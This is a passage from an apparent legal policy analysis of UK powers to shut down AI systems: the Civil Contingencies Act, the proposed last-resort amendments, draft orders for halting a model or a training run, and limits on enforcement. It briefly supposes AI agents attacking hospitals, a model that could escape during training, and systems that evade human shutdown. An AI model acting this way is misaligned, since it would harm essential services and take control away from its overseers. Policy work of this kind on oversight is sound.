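The government moved towards regulating AI in the autumn. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), a law firm's digest, reports a 12 October announcement that ministers would explore strengthening the Bill against AI risks to services such as hospitals and utilities, and look at how organisations could report near misses. On 19 October, the government tabled an amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow.

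Commentators disagree about how far the clause goes. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argued that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. She thought a developer could become a critical supplier because an energy company or data centre used its model. Miller, the chief technology officer of an AI security company, read the clause more narrowly and complained that it did too little. In *Cyber security*, an opinion piece for the broadcaster LBC written after the Lords had added the clause, he said it lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would capture, the minister said he might have to write to her.

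Neither writer describes a power to switch a model off, so the clause does not give ministers an alternative to Part 2. It could make emergency regulations easier to justify, because evidence from past incidents would help ministers show why an ordinary direction might be insufficiently effective. If Smith is right about critical suppliers, the clause may have a larger effect on Part 4, because ministers could probably also direct a developer that became a regulated body.

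By the end of November 2026, the Bill was near the end of its passage but not yet law. It had been through the Lords and MPs had debated it again, but Miller was still advising businesses not to wait for it. Until it receives royal assent and Part 4 comes into force, ministers cannot give these directions, and a company could not argue that ministers should have used that power instead.

### The last-resort amendment

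Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a power much closer to an off switch. His new clause 12 would allow regulations to give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that a data centre uses or deploys. UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026) lists eleven other sponsors as of 3 June 2026: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent.

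The trigger is an "AI security or operational emergency". The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

1. Something has compromised the security or operation of at least one relevant computer system.
2. An AI system that a data centre uses or deploys caused or contributed to the compromise, whether or not it acted autonomously.
3. The compromise poses a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security capabilities, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

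This trigger requires an existing compromise, so a warning about what a model may do later is not enough. The clause also defines "used or deployed" as available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to essential services, which rules out most models still in training. The definition might rule out the live attack as well, if a criminal group were running a private model that nobody else could use. Taken literally, the clause would then give no power to stop that model even if it were disabling hospitals.

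The preparation duties may be the most valuable part. Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order, provide secure communication channels for the Secretary of State and hold regular emergency exercises. Before restarting after a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. Part 2 cannot impose any of these duties until an emergency has begun or is imminent. In a fast attack, a rehearsed procedure for switching off the right machines might save more time than a quicker way of making law.

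Ministers would have to report to Parliament within seven days of a shutdown direction and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. If officials themselves closed premises or turned off systems, the company would be entitled to written reasons and could go to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or order compensation. But the clause sets no time limit on a shutdown, whereas emergency regulations lapse after thirty days at most.

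Failing to meet the preparation duties would be an offence, but the clause does not make it an offence to disobey the shutdown direction itself. The powers to close premises and turn systems off also depend on a reasonable belief that someone has committed, is committing or may be about to commit the preparation offence. As drafted, a company that had installed all the required equipment and then refused to use it might be in a stronger position than one that had installed nothing. Ministers could perhaps fix this in the regulations.

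Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows that the Commons grouped the clause with others for debate on 16 June. The Commons did not add it to the Bill.

### The version in the Lords

Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding of Winscombe tabled a revised version in the Lords. It fixes part of the problem with private models, because an emergency could arise from any AI system operating from a data centre, however few people had access to it. But the Secretary of State could still order the shutdown of an individual AI system only if it was deployed on a substantial scale. To stop a private model, ministers would apparently have to close the data centre that housed it, which could do much more damage than shutting down the model alone.

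The Lords version also places duties on AI providers, meaning those who deploy AI systems on a substantial scale, as well as on data centre operators. Its maximum penalty is two years in prison, compared with three months under emergency regulations. Because of a redrafting mistake, the duty to tell a company about its right to go to the High Court refers to the subsection on criminal penalties instead of the one on closing premises. A court could probably interpret the clause as intended, but Parliament would need to correct the mistake before passing it.

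Miller's account of the Bill in November mentions only one new AI clause, on gathering information. This suggests the Lords did not adopt the last-resort powers.

Two other proposals on the Lords list would apply earlier than a shutdown power. Lord Clement-Jones wanted the AI Security Institute to set safety standards for the most advanced systems and to make companies suspend or restrict systems that failed them. The Institute could act when a system's capabilities posed a material risk to essential services, without waiting for an attack. Baroness Kidron's "red lines" clause would require AI products regulated as digital services to pass an assessment by the Institute before anyone in Britain could use them. Developers would have to show, among other things, that their products could not evade human shutdown. But both proposals are mainly about deployment. Lord Clement-Jones's clause would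 let the Institute inspect developers and order "remedial action", which might include pausing a training run, but the examples he gave are limits on providing or deploying a system.

### What ministers said about the gap

Neither the minister nor the Earl of Effingham mentioned the Civil Contingencies Act in their opening speeches at the Lords second reading, so neither used Part 2 as a reason for or against a new power. The minister said that the government had no emergency power, but expressly limited that statement to the NIS Regulations. The statement is consistent with Part 2 being available for an AI emergency, and equally with nobody in the department having considered it. The government's other argument, that Britain cannot switch AI off alone, is about how far an order would reach.

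The speech contains a reason to want a direct power even though Part 2 exists. The minister said that in exceptional cases "even secondary legislation is too slow", and emergency regulations are secondary legislation. The minister was probably thinking of the ordinary kind, which can take months of consultation, and ministers can make emergency regulations much faster. But someone still has to draft them, and lawyers have to check them against every test in Part 2, whereas a direction under a power that already exists could be a single page.

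If ministers defend the Bill by telling Parliament that Part 4 is enough for any AI emergency, a company could quote them if they later claim that Part 4 might be insufficiently effective. Arguing instead that a shutdown power is unnecessary because Part 2 exists would be safer in court, but it would commit the government to relying on an untested law.

### How a dedicated power would change the test

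If Parliament created a power to shut down AI systems, ministers who still wanted to use Part 2 would have to explain why the new power was inadequate. The grounds in section 21(6) would be harder to use. The new power would probably be faster, a statute that named data centres and AI systems would leave less doubt about whether it applied, and compulsory shutdown equipment would make it more effective. Ministers would be in a similar position to 2020, when they already had a public health statute written for epidemics and chose it over Part 2.

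The last-resort amendment allows regulations but does not require them, so passing it would not immediately give ministers a power they could use. The minister told peers that most of the Bill's powers to make regulations would require consultation and the approval of both Houses. Until the regulations existed, Part 2 would be as available as it was before the amendment passed.

It is harder to say whether ministers could use Part 2 when a dedicated power exists but does not quite cover the situation. Suppose Parliament has passed Sobel's clause and ministers want to stop a training run, which the clause does not cover. They could say that Part 2 is necessary because the clause does not apply. The company could reply that Parliament considered when the government should be able to shut down AI, chose to require an actual compromise, and did not intend ministers to avoid that limit by using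 a general power. Courts have accepted arguments of this kind. In a 1999 case about baby walkers, the High Court held that Liverpool City Council could not use its general powers to get around the detailed safeguards in consumer safety law.

The government would probably still win. The baby walker case concerned a council's everyday powers, while Part 2 exists for situations that other statutes fail to cover, and section 21(6) expressly allows for overlap with them. But a shutdown power limited to deployed systems would strengthen the company's argument, especially if Parliament had debated including training runs and decided against it. Campaigners who want ministers to be able to stop a dangerous run should therefore be wary of such a power. It would help in the live attack, where ministers already have some options, but might make the training run slightly harder to deal with.

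### Applying the test to the three cases

In the live attack, action is plainly urgent, and the dispute would be about whether section 132 of the Communications Act is enough. If cutting the data centre's connections would end the attack, and the network company could do it within the hour, ministers should use section 132 first. They could turn to Part 2 if the agents had several routes to the internet, if disconnection would also cut off hospital records stored in the same building, or if lawyers could not quickly agree on what section 132 covered. At least one of these is likely in a real attack, so the necessity test would probably be met. Once Part 4 of the Bill is in force, ministers will also have to rule out using it before they turn to Part 2.

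Halting the training run easily meets the necessity test if the company refuses to stop, because no other power fits. The urgency test is met if the testers think the model could escape within days, but Parliament has ample time to pass a Bill if they expect the danger only when training finishes in four months. Between those extremes, ministers could use emergency regulations to pause the run for a week or two while Parliament considered a Bill. A court would accept that as urgent more readily than using Part 2 instead of legislation.

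Ministers have more options for dealing with the foreign-hosted model than they might expect, because many useful measures can be taken inside the United Kingdom. They could use section 132 to require Ofcom to restrict British networks from carrying traffic from particular data centres, and Part 4 would eventually let them order hospitals and power companies to disconnect vulnerable systems. Emergency regulations would be necessary only if they added something to these measures, for example by covering companies that no regulator supervises. An order to the American operator to switch off the model would add something only if the operator was likely to obey.

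## What emergency regulations could order

Once there is an emergency and an urgent need for new law, ministers can use section 22 to order almost anything that would help to stop an AI system. The harder tasks are to specify what must stop, clearly enough that an engineer can obey within the hour, and to make a rich company comply when the longest possible prison sentence is three months.

### The powers in section 22

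Under section 22, emergency regulations can do anything that an Act of Parliament could do, or that ministers could do under the royal prerogative (powers the Crown holds without an Act, such as command of the armed forces). The person making the regulations must be satisfied that each provision is appropriate for preventing, controlling or mitigating an aspect or effect of the emergency. This test is looser than the one in section 21, under which ministers must show that new law is necessary. They can then add supporting rules that are helpful but not necessary, such as a duty to keep records.

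Emergency regulations must be linked to the emergency, which limits what ministers can order. If agents built on a finished model were attacking hospitals, ministers could not ban the training of other models just because the attack had made AI regulation popular, since the ban would not stop the agents. They could, though, address an effect of the emergency without addressing its cause, for example by ordering hospitals to disconnect their vulnerable systems.

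Section 22(3) lists examples of what regulations can do, and the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Explanatory Notes* confirm that the list is not exhaustive. The natural basis for a halt is the power to prohibit "other specified activities", which is listed after bans on travel and public gatherings. These activities could include training a model, running one or copying one to another computer.

During the live attack, the power to give directions may be more useful. Regulations can give this power to a minister, an official or any other specified person, and the directions can be oral. AI agents might move to new machines within minutes, and ministers cannot make new regulations each time they do. An engineer from the AI Security Institute could instead be on site at the data centre, telling staff which machines to switch off next.

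Regulations can let officials requisition, confiscate or destroy property, with or without compensation. The government could requisition a data centre and run it with its own staff. Destruction could include deleting a model. Regulations could order this even if a company showed that a computer file is not "property", because the list of powers only gives examples and regulations can do anything an Act of Parliament could. A stronger objection is that deletion is permanent, while the regulations are temporary. If the testers turned out to be wrong, nobody could restore the model without repeating the training. It would usually be wiser to disconnect the machines and keep a sealed copy, although someone would then have to guard it.

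Ministers can also compel people to act. Regulations may require a person to perform a "function", which means any power or duty, including one that the regulations create. They could therefore order an electricity company to cut off power to a building, or a network engineer to isolate part of the building.

Setting aside other laws would mostly be useful for removing legal risks to those carrying out the halt and excuses for not complying with it. An official who switches off a company's computers without permission might commit an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, so the regulations should authorise officials to do this. They could also suspend any data protection rule that delayed the company from handing over records of what its customers had been running. Regulations could override contracts, as an Act of Parliament can, to protect a cloud company from being sued by the customers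 it disconnects.

Deploying the armed forces is probably the least useful of the listed powers. Regulations can let the Defence Council, the senior body in charge of the forces, authorise a deployment. Soldiers could guard a data centre or force their way into one, but few would know which of 10,000 machines to turn off.

Finally, regulations can create a tribunal, which could hear a company's objections within hours. The Act originally required ministers to consult an advisory council before creating one, but that section is no longer in force.

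### What "specified" demands of a drafter

Under section 22(4), "specified" means "specified by, or to be specified in accordance with, the regulations". A drafter can therefore describe the banned activity in the regulations, or set out how somebody will identify it later. The regulations might, for example, ban running any model that the Secretary of State lists in a notice.

Notices are faster, but the regulations should limit which models can go on the list, for example to those that the Secretary of State reasonably believes are taking part in the attack. When making the regulations, ministers have to be satisfied that every provision is appropriate and in due proportion, and they cannot judge that about a list that could include any model.

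A ban on "dangerous AI" would be too vague for an engineer to tell whether she was breaking it, and a criminal court would probably resolve the doubt in her favour. Plain wording matters more here than in most legislation, because the emergency regulations will be new to everyone and a data centre manager may have to read them during an attack. The Cabinet Office points out that existing emergency laws for a particular sector are easier to put into effect because people in that sector already know them.

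### The narrow order

The narrow order would stop one model at one data centre, and it suits the live attack. Like the two orders after it, it is only an outline, and would also need the opening statement, the rules on coordinators and the offences. It might read:

1. These Regulations have effect in relation to the South East region.
2. From 6 pm today, the operator of the data centre named in the Schedule, and any company that rents out computers there, must not run the machines listed in the Schedule or let anyone use them.
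3. They must not run the listed model, or any model derived from it, on other machines in the data centre, and must not copy it elsewhere.
4. An authorised officer may add machines to the list by written or oral direction, if the officer reasonably believes that the attacking agents are using them.
5. Rules 2 and 3 do not apply to a machine that a hospital or bank needs for an essential service, unless an authorised officer reasonably believes that the attacking agents are using it.
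6. Within one hour, the site manager must send the Secretary of State a signed statement that the listed machines are off, with readings from their electricity meters. Authorised officers may enter to check, and may switch off any listed machine themselves.

The draft lists machines first because a model is hard to identify. Attackers can rename the file. They can also change a single number in the model, which changes the digital fingerprint (a short code calculated from the file's contents) that investigators could use to identify it. The agents might also switch to another model.

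The choice of who must obey matters just as much, because one company may own the building, another may own the computers, and a third may be the customer running the model. In the live attack, the customer could be a criminal with a stolen credit card who will ignore any order, so the draft binds the owners of the building and the computers.

Exempting hospitals and banks by name would be a mistake, because the agents may be working through a hospital's hijacked account. Rule 5 therefore exempts particular machines and has an exception. The government knows that some data centres hold critical NHS patient data. The Record, a cyber security news site, reported that the government had promised a team of senior officials to monitor threats to the data centre sector and co-ordinate help after an incident. The team could save time by keeping a list of the hospitals and banks that use each large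 data centre.

The site manager's statement is weak evidence on its own, and so are the computers' logs if the attackers control the software that writes them. The meter readings and the officer's visit are harder to fake.

### The threshold order

The threshold order would ban UK training above a set amount of computation. It suits the training run, especially if ministers fear that other companies are about to build similar models:

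1. These Regulations have effect in relation to England, Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland.
2. A person must not carry on a training run in the United Kingdom if the run has passed 10^25 operations, or if the person intends it to.
3. An operation is one addition or one multiplication, at any level of precision. The total includes work done at other sites and work done to train any earlier model from which the run started.
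4. A company must not supply AI chips for a run if it knows, or has good reason to suspect, that the run breaks rule 2.
5. A developer may save the unfinished model, and may continue a run if the AI Security Institute gives written permission.
6. Within 24 hours, anyone who controls more than 1,000 AI chips at one site must report what the chips are doing, how many are in use and when the work began. They must keep records and admit inspectors.

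The number 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure as its threshold for presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10^14 operations a second, including time spent waiting for data and for other chips. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so they would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to perform 10^25 operations.

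Isambard-AI, a government-funded supercomputer in Bristol, would take longer to reach the threshold. It has 5,448 chips, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. At the same assumed speed, they would together perform about 2.2 × 10^18 operations a second and take 53 days.

The answer depends heavily on that assumption. *Isambard-AI* (2024), a technical paper on the machine, gives its speed as over 21 exaflops, or 2.1 × 10^19 operations a second, using 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format. At that speed it would reach the threshold in five and a half days. No real training run would sustain that speed, so the order has to count the operations actually performed. An inspector who does not trust the company's records can still use the published speed to work out the earliest date on which the run could have passed the threshold.

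A rule that only banned going over 10^25 operations would do almost nothing to a new run in its first month. Emergency regulations last at most thirty days, and a new run on 10,000 chips would not pass the threshold until day 29. On Isambard-AI, it would not pass the threshold before the regulations lapsed. Rule 2 avoids this problem by also covering runs that the developer intends to take past the limit, but intention is hard to prove, and a company could claim that it had always planned to stop at 9 × 10^24. A cap on the number of chips in any one run would be easier to check, but it would also catch some runs that were never going to be very large.

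Hospitals and banks need no special exemption, because the order stops a training run without closing the data centre. The British Heart Foundation researchers who use Isambard-AI to study proteins, for example, could continue their work. Ministers might not need the order to stop a run on Isambard-AI, since the government pays for the machine and could ask the university to stop it.

Electricity use would provide some evidence of compliance. The University of Bristol says that cooling adds only about 6 per cent to the energy Isambard-AI's computers use, so its meter mostly shows how heavily the computers are being used. In a traditional air-cooled supercomputer, cooling can almost double the total, which makes the reading less informative. A meter cannot distinguish training one large model from running many small ones, so inspectors would still need the records.

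### The general shutdown

The general shutdown would close every UK data centre that runs AI:

1. These Regulations have effect in relation to England, Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland.
2. The operator of a data centre that contains more than 100 AI chips must switch off those chips within one hour and every other computer there within 24 hours. The operator must not restart any of them without written permission from the Secretary of State.
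3. The 24-hour deadline does not apply to computers that support hospitals, emergency services, payments, energy, water, telephone networks, Parliament or the courts. The operator must keep these separate from any AI system.
4. Electricity companies must send the Secretary of State each data centre's meter readings every half hour. Operators must report any use of backup generators and admit inspectors.

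Counting chips is a crude way to decide which data centres run AI, and it misses models that run on ordinary processors. But an inspector can apply the test by looking, and the obvious alternative, using a general definition of an AI system, is much too wide. Sobel's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can infer from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That would cover an email spam filter or a bank's fraud checks, and so probably almost every data centre in the country.

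The exemption for Parliament and the courts is close to a legal requirement. Under section 22(5), ministers must have regard to the importance of letting Parliament, the High Court and the Court of Session (Scotland's highest civil court) deal with the regulations. If the order closed a data centre that held their email and case files, it would obstruct the institutions that have to examine it. Officials and coordinators would also need working systems to administer the shutdown.

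With so many exemptions, many data centres would have to stay open. The drafter might do better to order operators to switch off only their AI chips instead of closing whole data centres. That would stop most large models and do far less harm to everyone else, so it would be easier to defend as proportionate.

ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Lord Clement-Jones wants the government to have shutdown powers so it can halt a "runaway system" before it compromises critical infrastructure. If officials know where the system is running, the narrow order is enough. The general shutdown makes sense only if they do not know, or if the system has spread to too many data centres to list. The general shutdown would also conflict with existing plans, which, as The Record noted, exempt the sector from energy blackouts so that data centres keep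 running in a crisis.

### Coordinators

Under section 24, all three orders must require a senior minister to appoint an Emergency Coordinator for each of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland where the regulations apply, and a Regional Nominated Coordinator for each affected English region. The narrow order would need one coordinator, while the other two would each need twelve, nine of them for the English regions.

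The coordinators' main purpose is to help people carrying out the regulations to work together. They must follow ministers' directions and have regard to their guidance, and regulations can give them other functions. In a general shutdown they would have plenty to do, such as finding out which hospitals depended on a data centre and deciding in what order to restart the machines. Under the narrow order, which concerns a single building, a coordinator might have almost nothing to do. The drafter must still include the duty to appoint one, since leaving it out would give the company an easy argument that the regulations were invalid.

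The Act does not require coordinators to have any technical knowledge. It also denies them the Crown's legal immunities. Someone who closed the wrong data centre might therefore be sued personally, and few suitable people would accept the job unless the government promised to cover their costs.

### Limits on offences and penalties

Section 23 bans military conscription but does not mention compulsory civilian work, so ministers could still order a data centre engineer to switch off a machine. Regulations cannot prohibit strikes or other industrial action, so if the engineers were on strike, ministers would have to find someone else to do it.

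The limits on criminal offences are more of a problem. Regulations can create offences only for breaking the regulations, disobeying a direction or order given under them, or obstructing someone carrying them out. Only a magistrates' court, or in Scotland a sheriff sitting without a jury, can try these offences. The maximum penalty is three months in prison and a level 5 fine, the top level on the standard scale for minor offences. Ministers cannot change criminal procedure to speed up a trial. They also cannot use emergency regulations to raise the maximum penalty, because the regulations cannot amend Part 2.

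The maximum level 5 fine is no longer the same throughout the United Kingdom. It is £5,000 in Scotland, under the *Criminal Procedure (Scotland) Act 1995*, and £5,000 in Northern Ireland, under *The Fines and Penalties (Northern Ireland) Order 1984*. In England and Wales, it is probably unlimited. Since March 2015, section 85 of the *Legal Aid, Sentencing and Punishment of Offenders Act 2012* has turned any power to create a summary offence with a maximum fine of £5,000 or more into a power to create one with a fine of any amount. The official commentary on the 2012 Act confirms that the change applies to powers to create offences as well as to existing offences.

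Section 85 does not name the Civil Contingencies Act, but it probably applies to it, because it covers any power that was already in an Act when section 85 came into force. A company could argue that Parliament meant the limit in section 23 as a special safeguard on an exceptional power, though that argument is probably weak. Ministers can exempt particular powers from section 85, so a drafter should check that they have not exempted this one.

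### Whether a large company would obey

The maximum fine in Scotland, £5,000, would not deter a large AI company. If renting a chip costs £2 an hour, 10,000 chips cost £20,000 an hour, so the fine would equal the cost of fifteen minutes of training. Officers could give a new direction every hour and treat each refusal as a separate offence. Even then, a company that refused for a full day would pay at most £120,000 in fines, compared with £480,000 for the chips.

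An unlimited fine is a more serious threat, but the trial would almost certainly take place after the regulations had lapsed. By then the company might have finished a model worth far more than any fine magistrates were likely to impose.

Prison is a better deterrent because it punishes individuals, and few engineers or executives would risk even a short sentence for their employer. The regulations should therefore place duties on named individuals, such as the site manager and the chief executive, as well as on the company. Many statutes make directors guilty of an offence that their company commits with their consent. Emergency regulations may not be able to do this, because section 23 permits so few kinds of offence. A direct order to the chief executive is safer, since section 23 clearly permits making it an offence to disobey one.

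The government could also ask the High Court for an injunction ordering the company to comply. Anyone who defied the injunction would be in contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison. The three-month limit on prison sentences probably would not apply, because it covers only offences that the regulations create.

Physical powers make up for most of the weakness in the penalties. The regulations could copy the powers in Sobel's clause to close premises, turn off systems and take any other action necessary to control the risk. If an officer can enter the building and cut power to the right machines, it matters little whether the company fears a fine. This works best against a training run, which is easy to find.

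Physical powers are less reliable if officers cannot tell which machines to switch off, since cutting power to the whole building could harm its other customers. Officers also cannot recover a model that the company copied elsewhere before they arrived. The order should therefore ban copying from the moment it takes effect, and officers should reach the building before the company has had much time to react.

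## How far an order would reach in practice

Emergency regulations can bind anyone in the United Kingdom and perhaps some companies abroad, but ministers can enforce them only against people, buildings and money within the country. An order could stop a particular machine in Slough, but it would barely affect the world's supply of AI, because Britain probably has less than 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

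### Where the regulations apply

Section 23(2), as enacted, requires the regulations to specify the Parts of the United Kingdom or regions "in relation to which" they have effect. Each Part or region includes the adjacent territorial sea, fishing waters and continental shelf. Ministers could therefore close a data centre on a barge in the Thames estuary, or make a company shut down an undersea internet cable where it approaches the coast. They could not close a data centre in Jersey, because the Act extends only to the United Kingdom, which does not include Jersey.

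The Act does not specify whether emergency regulations should name the region that contains the computers or the one that suffers the damage. If AI agents running in Slough are disabling hospitals in Manchester, the regulations should name the South East, because the data centre staff who must follow them are there. They should also name the North West if hospitals there must disconnect anything, and London if the agents could easily move to machines there.

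An emergency can start abroad, but it is less clear whether the regulations can forbid conduct there. Ministers could argue that "in relation to" England is wider than "in" England, so an order to stop attacking English hospitals would have effect in relation to England wherever the attacker is. Regulations can also do whatever an Act of Parliament can, and some Acts cover conduct overseas. The Computer Misuse Act, for example, makes it a crime to hack British computers from another country.

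A company could answer that section 22 expressly lets regulations apply to areas of sea, which would be odd if they could already apply worldwide. Courts also presume that legislation does not govern what foreigners do abroad. In 2021 the Supreme Court relied on that presumption to stop the Serious Fraud Office from forcing KBR, an American engineering company, to hand over documents it held outside the UK. The court added that a British company would have had to produce documents it held abroad.

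On that reasoning, emergency regulations could probably require a British company to stop a training run it controls in Texas. They could probably also restrict what an American company may offer to customers in Britain. A court would be much more reluctant to let them control what an American company runs in Virginia.

### Foreign companies with a presence in Britain

A foreign company with servers in Britain is in much the same position as a British one. Ministers can give orders to whoever runs the building, and officers can enter it if nobody obeys.

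A company with British staff but no British servers is harder to stop. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have offices in London. Ministers could forbid engineers there to work on a training run in Texas, but the run would continue without them. Ministers could also order an engineer to stop the run remotely, but her employer could withdraw her access within minutes, and she might break American law by using it against the company's wishes. The staff would probably be more useful for telling officials whom to contact in California.

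If a company has customers but no staff or assets in Britain, there is nothing to seize and nobody to prosecute. American courts do not generally enforce other countries' criminal penalties. The company might still co-operate to keep selling to British businesses or the NHS. Otherwise ministers would have to act against its customers or the networks that connect them to it.

### How much AI runs in Britain

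Estimates of Britain's total data centre capacity, measured by the electricity the sites can use, range from about 1.6 to 2 gigawatts (GW). Computer Weekly's *Data dive* counted 1.59 GW at just under 190 sites, most of them small, while Building's *Cost model* gave 1.8 GW for mid-2026. The United States has about 22 times as much, according to *Data Centres* (2026) by techUK, the technology industry's trade body. Most of the capacity in both countries is for cloud and business services, not AI training.

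AI computing power is harder to count. *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by the data centre company TRG Datacenters, lists six AI clusters in Britain with the combined power of about 120,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. But it gives the United States 39.7 million, more than twice the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives for the whole world. The ranking therefore probably includes planned machines, and its British figure may also be too high.

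It is safer to work out an upper limit on Britain's share. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 per cent, leaving about a tenth for everyone else. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that Europe now has roughly 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, mostly in the Nordic countries. If that figure includes Britain, the British share must be below 2.5 per cent. Isambard-AI in Bristol has about 0.03 per cent of Stanford's world total, if each of its chips counts as one H100.

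Switching off every AI chip in Britain would change little elsewhere. Stanford HAI reports that world AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If Britain removed 2.5 per cent of the total, growth in other countries at that rate would replace it in about eight days.

No leading developer has announced that it trains its largest models in Britain. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it can use its American parent's data centres around the world. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's data, attributes nearly all the computation behind frontier models (the most advanced ones) to the United States and China, though it goes by the countries associated with each model rather than where the computers are. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* advised Britain not to compete in training frontier models. For now, the training run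 in the working case is more likely to involve a smaller developer or a specialised model than the next flagship from OpenAI or Anthropic.

That could change, because any new data centres would give ministers more to switch off. The government wants 6 GW of AI data centres by 2030, about three times the country's entire present capacity, according to The Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026). It may well miss the target. Microsoft pulled out of a planned £2 billion site in Essex in October 2026, and The Week's *How the UK became a data centre hub* reports that OpenAI paused work on one in the north of England because of energy costs.

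### Cutting the power or closing a site

Staff at a data centre can switch off a known machine in minutes, and could probably shut down a whole building in an orderly way within hours. The local electricity distributor can disconnect the site quickly, but batteries take over at once and diesel generators follow, often with enough fuel for at least a day. If the staff refuse to co-operate, officers therefore have to get into the building.

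Closing data centres to halt AI would mainly harm customers who use them for other things. Slough has more than 30 data centres, according to Data Centre & Network News' *How Slough became Europe's largest DC cluster*, which draws on a report by an operator there. Many of them serve British "availability zones", groups of data centres that cloud companies keep separate so that one group can fail without the others. Just over half the country's data centre capacity is in London and along the M4 motorway, according to Computer Weekly, so closing every site in that corridor would stop many services besides AI.

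Closing one site may not be enough, because the strongest AI systems run across many computers, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out. Cloud customers can also set their programs to restart elsewhere when a building fails, so a power cut in Slough could lead the cloud company's software to restart the agents in Dublin. The operator should therefore turn off automatic restarts first.

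A-Team Insight, a financial technology publication, warns that a domestic order may affect only part of an AI system while the model or its backup is in another country. It recommends that companies map in advance how the parts connect. Without such a map, officials may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and disabling unrelated services.

### Ending a customer's jobs

A cloud operator can stop a customer's programs without anyone going to the data centre. Once the operator knows which account to suspend, this should take minutes and affect nobody else. It is the best option for the live attack if the agents are running on rented computers. Finding the account may take much longer, because investigators have to trace the attack through network logs and billing records. Suspending the programs is better than deleting them, because the frozen machines may hold evidence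 of how the attack worked.

The order would often go to an American company. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The British subsidiary that runs the data centre may be unable to suspend an account if the people and systems that control accounts are abroad. This may not matter much, because a cloud company is unlikely to defend a customer who is attacking hospitals.

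Attackers can open new accounts with stolen cards or move to another provider. If they are using a hospital's hijacked account, suspending it could cause some of the disruption they intended.

### Refusing British users

A developer can turn away British customers by checking their billing details and internet addresses, probably within hours. The US set a precedent in 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using its Mythos and Fable models. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* says Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it had no way to separate American users from the rest. Startup Coalition's *Trump's Anthropic Kill Switch is the AI Wake Up Call Britain Needs*, an article by a British lobby group, says the order came overnight. A British order would be technically easier to follow, because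 a company can check a user's location more easily than their nationality. But Anthropic is an American company and had far more reason to obey the US government than it would have to obey the British one.

Refusing British users would be a poor response to an attack. Attackers abroad would keep their access, and attackers in Britain could appear to be abroad by using a VPN to send their internet traffic through another country. British hospitals would lose the model, perhaps while their security staff were using it to find and repair the weaknesses under attack. The measure makes more sense if the danger comes from ordinary use, such as a faulty update that makes a popular agent delete its customers' files.

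### Blocking at network level

British internet providers already block some websites, such as those that courts have found distribute pirated films. A single provider can probably block an address in minutes, but getting every network in the country to do it could take a day or more.

Blocking the model's own address would stop British customers from using it, with the same drawbacks as an order to refuse them service. Blocking the attack traffic is more useful, but attackers can keep changing servers or send their commands through hijacked computers inside Britain. Many cloud customers also share addresses, so blocking one can block others. When Russia tried to block the messaging service Telegram in 2018, it blocked millions of Amazon and Google addresses, and unrelated businesses lost service while Telegram mostly kept working.

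Shutting the undersea cables would be harder to evade, though satellite links would remain. It would also cut Britain off from many of the foreign computers its banks and hospitals rely on. A hospital under attack would do better to disconnect its own vulnerable systems, which its staff can do quickly without waiting for the rest of the country.

### Copies that people have already downloaded

None of these measures can recall a copy of a model. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and thieves may copy the others. A model made up of a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. According to Mondaq, switching off software on a user's own machine requires remote access and works only if the user has not disabled the switch. Emergency regulations could make it a crime to run the model, and most businesses would comply,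 but the police would have to find everyone else. Large operations are easier to find. A single server with eight AI chips might be enough to run one copy, but an attack by thousands of agents would need many such servers. Orders to data centres could therefore limit the size of attacks that use downloaded copies, at least those run from within Britain.

### The dispute over a kill switch

On 11 September 2026, the Cabinet Office rejected calls for a kill switch, after peers proposed their version of the last-resort amendment. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) quotes a government spokesperson as saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and reports the spokesperson's view that blocking access to models in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Officials said they were considering further targeted measures.

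Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI development, made a similar point more starkly when he told the BBC that superintelligent systems created in the United States would still steamroll Britain (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*).

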